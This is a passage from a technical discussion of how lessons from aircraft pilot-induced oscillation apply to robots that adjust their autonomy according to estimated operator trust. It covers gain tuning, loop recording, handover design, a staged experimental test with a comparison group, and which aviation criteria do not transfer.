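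Limiting how fast autonomy can change is a poor substitute for lowering the gain. If the robot may change its autonomy by only one level per interaction, then after a large fall in estimated trust it could still be reducing its autonomy when trust has begun to recover. A rate-limited control surface lags in the same way after a large command. A lower gain makes every change smaller without adding this lag.

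A more selective remedy, based on the Shuttle's adaptive filter, is to lower the gain only near the frequency of the oscillation. A trust-based allocator could look for a repeating pattern in trust and autonomy and respond less strongly when it finds one. The principle applies, but the remedy could be slow to work, because the Shuttle filter could need about three cycles to approach its full effect, or 24 interactions in the invented loop. A permanently low gain, or an average over a few interactions, would act from the start.

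Holding autonomy at a fixed level is another general remedy, because it removes the robot's part of the feedback. In the invented loop, a 10-point deviation in trust then shrinks to about 0.6 points after eight interactions. But the calculation covers only trust, so it does not show that the fixed level is safe for the task. A robot that is holding a heavy object or steadying itself in wind may need to keep controlling some things itself, just as the Gripen, an unstable aircraft, needs its flight control system to stay in the air.

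Designers also need recordings of the whole loop. The National Research Council found that flight tests almost always recorded coupling events in enough detail for engineers to analyse and fix them, but the recorders on airliners often did not. For a trust-based robot, the recording would include each trust estimate, each change of autonomy, and the operator's actions and ratings, all timestamped by the same clock.

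### Lessons that need evidence from people

Announcing a change of mode has an uncertain effect on trust. Li and colleagues suggest that the following truck could display a message saying that it has detected uncertain driving and is increasing its distance. This might keep the driver from mistaking caution for incompetence, but it might also annoy a driver who disagrees with the assessment, and so lower trust further. Their study did not test the message. The YF-22's pilot knew he had raised the landing gear but not how sensitive the stick had become, so an announcement also has to convey how the robot will now respond.

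A safe handover also depends on the people taking over. Eraslan and colleagues describe last-minute transfers from automation as "bumpy and late". They propose relaxing the system's performance goals to keep some control in reserve, which they call graceful command degradation. A robot could slow down or simplify its task before asking the operator to take over, and report which corrections it had been making. Experiments would need to test whether operators understand the report in time to use it.

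Demanding tests are needed because an ordinary session may never include the conditions that make the loop unstable. The National Research Council noted that separate development programmes, including those for the 777 and the F-14, had independently reached this conclusion for aircraft. It also warned that a simulator may give only subtle signs of a problem, such as a higher workload, or a response that changes a lot when the pilot becomes more aggressive. A test for trust-based allocation could have three stages:

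1. With trust-based allocation switched off, the experimenters raise and lower autonomy on a fixed schedule, for example four interactions at each level. They measure how far trust follows and how late.
2. They combine this response with the gain and delay of the allocation rule to predict whether the loop will be stable.
3. They switch the allocation on, stage a sudden failure, and record several cycles. A comparison group meets the same failure with autonomy fixed.

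Without the comparison group, experimenters could blame the allocation rule for swings in trust that would have occurred anyway.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) cites research in which a confident group lost trust more slowly after violations than a sceptical group, and recovered more of it. A test therefore needs varied participants. For example, the optimistic group in the study of 51 people reacted strongly to performance, which would raise the loop's gain. This group was 8.2% of participants, or about four people, so its estimated response is rough. If the true share is similar, a test needs about 35 randomly chosen participants for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Selecting people by their measured reactions would be more efficient than random sampling.

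### Lessons that do not transfer

The numerical rules from aviation do not apply to trust. A gain margin of 1.5 describes attentive pilots in demanding tasks, and the usual frequencies of pilot-induced oscillation depend on human reflexes and how aircraft move, so neither gives a safe limit for an allocation rule. The standard criteria for predicting Category I oscillations have no direct equivalent for trust because they rely on measurements of how aircraft respond to the stick.

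Designers also should not copy the Shuttle filter's way of lowering a gain without the pilot noticing. In a trust loop, the robot measures the operator's beliefs about it, among other things. If the robot becomes less responsive without the operator noticing, the operator may base those beliefs on behaviour that no longer reflects what the robot can do, and misjudge when to rely on it.
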